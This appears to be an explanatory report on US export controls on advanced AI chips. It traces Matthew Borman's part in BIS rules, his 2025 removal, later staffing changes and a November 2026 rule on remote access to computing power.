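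BIS issued these measures while it was still working through public comments on three earlier chip rules. The speed led to an error in the definition of advanced memory. BIS had based the definition on theoretical dimensions from an industry roadmap, then found that actual products with the same capability had larger cells and fell outside it. It corrected the figures in January, raising the maximum cell area from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres.

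### The rule of January 2025: what foundries must assume

The other major rule Borman signed addressed a weakness in how foundries checked their orders. A foundry often has to rely on the customer's description of a chip's performance, because its contract may forbid it to examine the design file, and performance can be hard to judge even with the file.

In 2023 BIS had told foundries to treat high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign that a product probably needed a licence. But chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold. A customer could order chips with just under 50 billion transistors, then have another company package them into a more powerful product. BIS reported persistent attempts to get around the controls through shell companies and intermediaries.

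The new rule reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip falls under 3A090.a, and is meant for a data centre, if it uses a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process or non-planar transistors. They then need a licence to send it anywhere in the world, unless they can rebut the presumption in one of three ways:

1. **A trusted designer vouches for the chip.** An approved or authorised designer provides a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's performance is below the 3A090.a thresholds. BIS approved 33 designers at the start, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek.
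2. **The foundry packages the chip itself.** It must do so outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. **An approved packaging company does the work.** It must confirm the same transistor limit. BIS approved 24 companies, including Amkor and Samsung.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. A foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre by the chip's area, and an estimate under the limit is enough. If the process fits 100 million and the area is 250 square millimetres, the estimate is 25 billion, which is under the limit. The real number may be much lower.

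BIS tried to keep ordinary trade moving. Until 13 April 2026, chip designers headquartered in Taiwan or listed partner countries counted as authorised if they had no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country and let the foundry send BIS information about them. After that date, a designer would have to apply for approval and could rely on authorised status for only 180 days. BIS expected 375 more licence applications a year, a small addition to the nearly 40,000 it handled in 2023.

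The licence table for 3A090, the published rule's most important entry, mistakenly applied one of the main controls to everything "except 3A090.a", the category containing the most powerful chips. Another section of the regulations already stated the correct requirement, so the error made the regulations contradictory but did not clearly exempt those chips. Borman signed the correction about three weeks after President Trump returned to office.

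The AI Diffusion rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published a day before the foundry rule, was broader. It introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and a control on the weights, or learned parameters, of certain advanced closed AI models. It also used total processing performance to limit how much computing power many countries could import under licence. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

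### How much of this was Borman's work?

Officials above Borman set the aim of the controls. Three weeks before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. Alan Estevez, as Under Secretary, had the formal power to decide BIS policy. Kendler was responsible for issuing the regulations, and she signed the two rules that established the chip test.

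People below Borman or outside the agency did much of the technical work. Kendler credited BIS's licensing officers and the intelligence services with the research behind the first rule. Eileen Albanese, the office director who had been the contact for both rules Borman signed in April 2020, was also the contact for questions about this one. Aaron Amundson, who ran the division for information technology controls, was the contact for the 2023 chip revision. BIS also consulted its Technical Advisory Committees, which include industry experts, before the first rule, and worked with them extensively on the new 3A090 thresholds.

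Borman signed the December 2022 listings, but the interagency End-User Review Committee chose the names, so his signature there is weaker evidence of influence than his signature on the later chip rules. The committee added YMTC because of the risk that it would pass goods to Huawei and the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision. It added the Cambricon companies for seeking American products to support China's military modernisation.

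The best evidence that Borman played a larger role is Estevez's account, in which the political leadership set the strategy and then turned to Borman to carry it out. Estevez ran BIS throughout the period of the Biden chip rules, so he saw this firsthand. His account makes it likely that Borman helped turn the White House's aim into workable controls, including those that Kendler signed. It does not connect Borman to any particular choice, such as the 600-gigabyte threshold that allowed exports of the A800.

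Borman's experience with allied governments would also have been useful, since many companies complained that the United States had imposed the equipment controls without its allies. He had spent a week in Brussels negotiating the Russia controls, and from 2024 he oversaw BIS's new International Policy Office. These are reasons to expect that he contributed to talks on chip equipment, but they don't show what he did in them.

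Public briefings do not show clearly what part Borman played. BIS held an hour-long briefing on the day it published the first rule, but later described the speakers only as its "leadership". Julia Khersonsky, one of Borman's two deputies, gave the briefing on the AI Diffusion rule, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). She may have been presenting work that he supervised, but by then he was no longer the only senior career official explaining the chip controls to the public.

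## Why was Borman removed, what has he said since, and who does the work now?

The Trump administration pushed Borman out of BIS in February 2025 and gave no public reason at the time. He moved to the law firm Akin and the think tank CSIS, where he has defended the chip controls but warned that new ones need careful design. Katherine Reid now has a version of his old title. Julia Khersonsky, one of his two former deputies, has signed several of the main rules since he left.

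### The removal and the other departures

Reuters' *Trump administration pushes out top China export policy official, sources say* relied on three unnamed people, who said the administration had forced Borman out. Alper and Freifeld reported in a shorter and apparently earlier version of the story that the administration had asked him to resign. The two accounts are compatible, since asking an official to resign is one way to force him out. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the reporters could not immediately reach Borman.

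Any account of why Borman was removed is inference. Reuters reported the removal in the context of a wider effort to shrink the government and oust career officials, whom the administration often accused, without evidence, of trying to subvert its agenda. That is the most likely explanation, but nobody Reuters quoted linked his removal to a particular rule or disagreement.

Borman may also have been removed over a dispute about China policy. James Rockas, BIS's acting Under Secretary for most of February 2025, had contributed to Project 2025, a conservative plan for overhauling the federal government. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses*, the plan accused BIS of failing to keep dual-use goods from US adversaries and called for much broader controls on China. Rockas may have blamed Borman for these alleged failures, but there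 is no direct evidence that he did. The administration later loosened some chip controls, so its China policy is weak evidence of why it wanted Borman gone.

Eileen Albanese, whose office licensed semiconductor exports, left at about the same time, according to all three of Reuters' sources. Two of them said the administration had forced her out too. Karen NiesVogel, the director of Exporter Services, also left or was about to leave, but people who knew her thinking told Export Compliance Daily that she had long planned to retire. By June the outlet was reporting that dozens of career officials had left US enforcement agencies since the administration began, including BIS engineers, division directors and EAR specialists.

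The political appointees also changed quickly. Robert Burkett, the BIS chief of staff and another Project 2025 contributor, replaced Rockas as acting Under Secretary in late February. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Project 2025 Contributor No Longer With BIS as Deputy Undersecretary* (2025), Rockas stayed as deputy under secretary until April, when he moved to the State Department and Joe Bartlett, BIS's legislative affairs director, replaced him.

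Freifeld and Shepardson (2026) reported in *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say* that the administration pushed out Elizabeth Cannon in January 2026. Cannon ran a separate part of BIS that investigates foreign threats to technology supply chains and had effectively barred nearly all Chinese cars from the US market. Their sources said the administration would have reassigned her if she had not resigned, and planned to give the job to a political appointee. BIS did comment this time, saying the staffing changes would strengthen the office.

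### Borman's views since leaving

Borman is senior counsel in Akin's international trade group, according to the University of Maryland's *Mattew Borman*, a short biography that misspells his first name. Akin advises companies on the rules he used to issue. Akin's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* noted that the October 2023 chip rules left questions open, including whether BIS would restrict access to computing power through cloud services. Akin's clients can gain or lose a great deal from the answers. Borman also has a personal stake in how the chip controls are judged, since he signed some of them.

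Borman gave his fullest public account in a June 2025 CSIS interview, which Export Compliance Daily covered in *Former Official*. He argued that the controls had so far kept Chinese factories from making the most advanced chips. As evidence, he said that China had obtained some chips it should not have, but that its own factories had not made them.

If Chinese buyers go to the trouble of evading controls to get foreign chips, domestic factories are probably not meeting their needs. This does not show how much of the shortfall the controls caused, because such chips are hard to make and that difficulty might have held China back anyway.

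The interviewer raised two common objections with Borman, that lost sales in China deprive American companies of revenue they would spend on research, and that the controls push China to develop its own technology faster. Borman saw "validity to both perspectives" and said the controls should be calibrated to concentrate on technology that matters and that the United States can control effectively. Otherwise an adversary can buy the same technology from a foreign firm, and only the American supplier loses.

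He used AI chips as an example of how hard this is. He understood the policy's goal to be stopping China from training large language models, but he wondered whether other uses of AI also posed serious security risks. Covering those uses would mean restricting more chips, which raises the question of whether manufacturers could find enough buyers outside China. He said it was "relatively easy to put controls in place" and much harder to foresee their consequences, including retaliation. CSIS returned to the subject in August with *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*, an exchange involving Borman, Marco Macchiavelli and CSIS's Navin Girishankar.

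Borman's most specific proposal was for BIS to have data on goods leaving third countries, similar to the data it has on goods shipped under US export licences. That would have helped against the resale of restricted goods to Russia. He said that companies use only about half of the export licences they receive, and that BIS had no good information on what was shipped under them until President George W. Bush's second term.

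He was also wary of putting export controls into trade negotiations. The other country may lack the legal authority or the political will to impose them, and the negotiated controls could end up weaker than the original US ones. The CSIS biography page lists five items by or featuring him, all from June to August 2025.

### Who holds the posts and signs the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's leadership page is undated, but it lists a successor to Cannon, so it dates from 2026. Only Khersonsky still holds the post she had in Export Administration at the end of 2024.

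| Post | End of 2024 | 2026 leadership page |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant Secretary for Export Administration | Thea Kendler | Noah Jaffe, performing the duties |
| Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary | Matthew Borman | Katherine Reid |
| Deputy Assistant Secretary for Strategic Trade | Julia Khersonsky | Julia Khersonsky |
| Deputy Assistant Secretary for Technology Security | Eric Longnecker | Jessica Curyto |

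It is unclear whether Reid is a career civil servant, as Borman was. The page also lists the End-User Review Committee in Khersonsky's branch, which also includes the staff who draft rules.

Khersonsky signed *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025. Previously, Entity List restrictions did not apply to a listed company's legally separate foreign subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. Under the new rule, the restrictions automatically cover any foreign company in which listed entities together own 50% or more. If one listed company owns 30% of a firm and another owns 25%, their combined 55% stake makes the firm subject to the same licence requirements as its owners. BIS took the 50% standard from the Treasury's sanctions programme.

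Less than two months later, BIS suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 in response to trade talks with China, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Borman had warned in June about the risks of bargaining over export controls, though he was talking about controls that other countries might adopt.

Khersonsky also signed BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China. Under the rule, BIS reviews applications case by case, rather than presuming refusal, for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The performance limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which the strictest controls begin. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for this review.

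The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders, and that its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before they leave the country.

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow these sales in return for a 25% fee to the government (JD Supra, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, by then Under Secretary, defended the policy when BIS (2026) announced the rule, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen American technology. Khersonsky's signature put the President's decision into effect, so it isn't evidence that she favoured it.

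### Warren's nomination

Trump nominated Abby Warren, a lawyer, to be Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, the post directly above Reid's. She appeared before the Senate Banking Committee in the week of 20 July 2026, according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026). Asked how she would keep advanced chips from China, Warren said she would start from the Export Control Reform Act. She said she favoured controls where there were "significant national security concerns" but would weigh their economic cost.

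Her answers on specific cases were cautious. Senator Jack Reed raised reports that Chinese-owned companies had imported Nvidia and AMD chips through a loophole that the government later closed. Warren said she was not aware of any such loophole but promised to review the rules. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked about the recent easing of controls on the United Arab Emirates, citing reports that career officials were worried about links between the Emirati technology company G42 and China. She said she knew of no specific concerns and valued the career staff's expertise.

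It is unclear whether the Senate has confirmed her. The leadership page lists Jaffe as doing the job, but BIS may have last updated the page before any vote.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A long-standing gap in export controls let a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip rent time on one in another country. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

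BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, narrows the gap. It has four main parts:

- **Data centres.** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
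- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.
- **Foundries.** Chip factories have fewer ways to rebut the presumption, created by the January 2025 rule Borman signed, that an advanced chip needs a licence.
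- **AI Diffusion rule.** BIS formally rescinds this rule, which it had announced it would drop in May 2025 and had never enforced.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the data-centre control's threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12,000,000. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992, so about 2,400 of them would reach it. Chips in separate data centres count together if the operator networks them to work as a unit.

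The control also requires an operator to get a licence if its data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after receiving the chips. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. BIS will judge applications case by case. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that select what shoppers or social media users see, are exempt.

The rescission removes the AI Diffusion rule's worldwide licensing and its control on AI model weights. But BIS kept some provisions, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

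It is not confirmed who signed the November rule. Khersonsky is the most likely, given the rules she had already signed, but Jaffe or someone more senior could have signed it. The contacts for questions are two BIS division directors, Timothy Mooney for regulatory policy and Patrick McCartney for AI and computers.

BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's foreign-policy staff, although on another rule those contacts would suggest that BIS staff had written the draft. BIS may have wanted to distance itself from a contentious rule, and its staff may still have fitted the text into the regulations. The statement is nevertheless unusually direct evidence that the policy and much of the drafting came from outside the agency. The 2018 Act does not even require the Commerce Secretary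 to consult the Treasury on the control list.

### Has the turnover slowed BIS down?

Meghan Harris, who held senior posts at BIS and the National Security Council in Trump's first term, told Export Compliance Daily in 2025 that losing expert regulation writers "will slow things down". Bill Reinsch, a former senior BIS official, called Borman "indispensable" and predicted mistakes. Reinsch also said Borman led the writing of the 2022 Russia controls. That credits Borman with more of the drafting than his own account of his negotiations in Brussels does, and Reinsch had left the agency long before the controls were written.

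Licensing did slow, but the first delay came from a review that Rockas began in early February 2025, before Borman left. The review put many new applications on hold. A former official told senators that BIS was giving the acting Under Secretary applications the departments had already agreed on, so that he could decide them personally, and argued that this broke the law. BIS did not respond to questions about the hold. It resumed work on some applications in late February, but lawyers believed it was still holding the most sensitive ones. BIS was also already short of licensing officers, partly because the Biden-era chip rules had brought in so many applications.

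Miller & Chevalier found that from the start of 2025 to mid-2026, BIS took longer on average to process licences and engaged less with the public. The firm cited staff turnover and a long government shutdown "among other factors", but gave no processing times and did not try to separate the causes. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also describes the Commerce Department as engaging less with industry and concentrating on enforcement. This shift may be as much a deliberate choice as a result of losing staff.

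BIS added 466 names to the Entity List in 2023, 143 in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. Turnover could have contributed to the decline, but 82 of the 2025 additions came in March, the month after Borman's removal, and the trade talks with China gave the administration a reason to hold back afterwards. BIS had also designed the Affiliates rule partly to reduce the need for individual listings, but then suspended it.

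BIS could still produce a rule quickly when the President wanted it to. It published the H200 rule 38 days after Trump's announcement, though this was a fairly short text that changed how officials judge applications. BIS took 18 months from the first announcement to formally rescind the AI Diffusion rule. It had promised a replacement without settling what it would contain, so indecision over policy probably explains some of that delay.

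New money has gone mainly to enforcement. BIS received an extra $44 million for the 2026 financial year to enforce controls and protect sensitive technology, and began hiring agents and overseas officers. It has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team and add specialised engineers to it.
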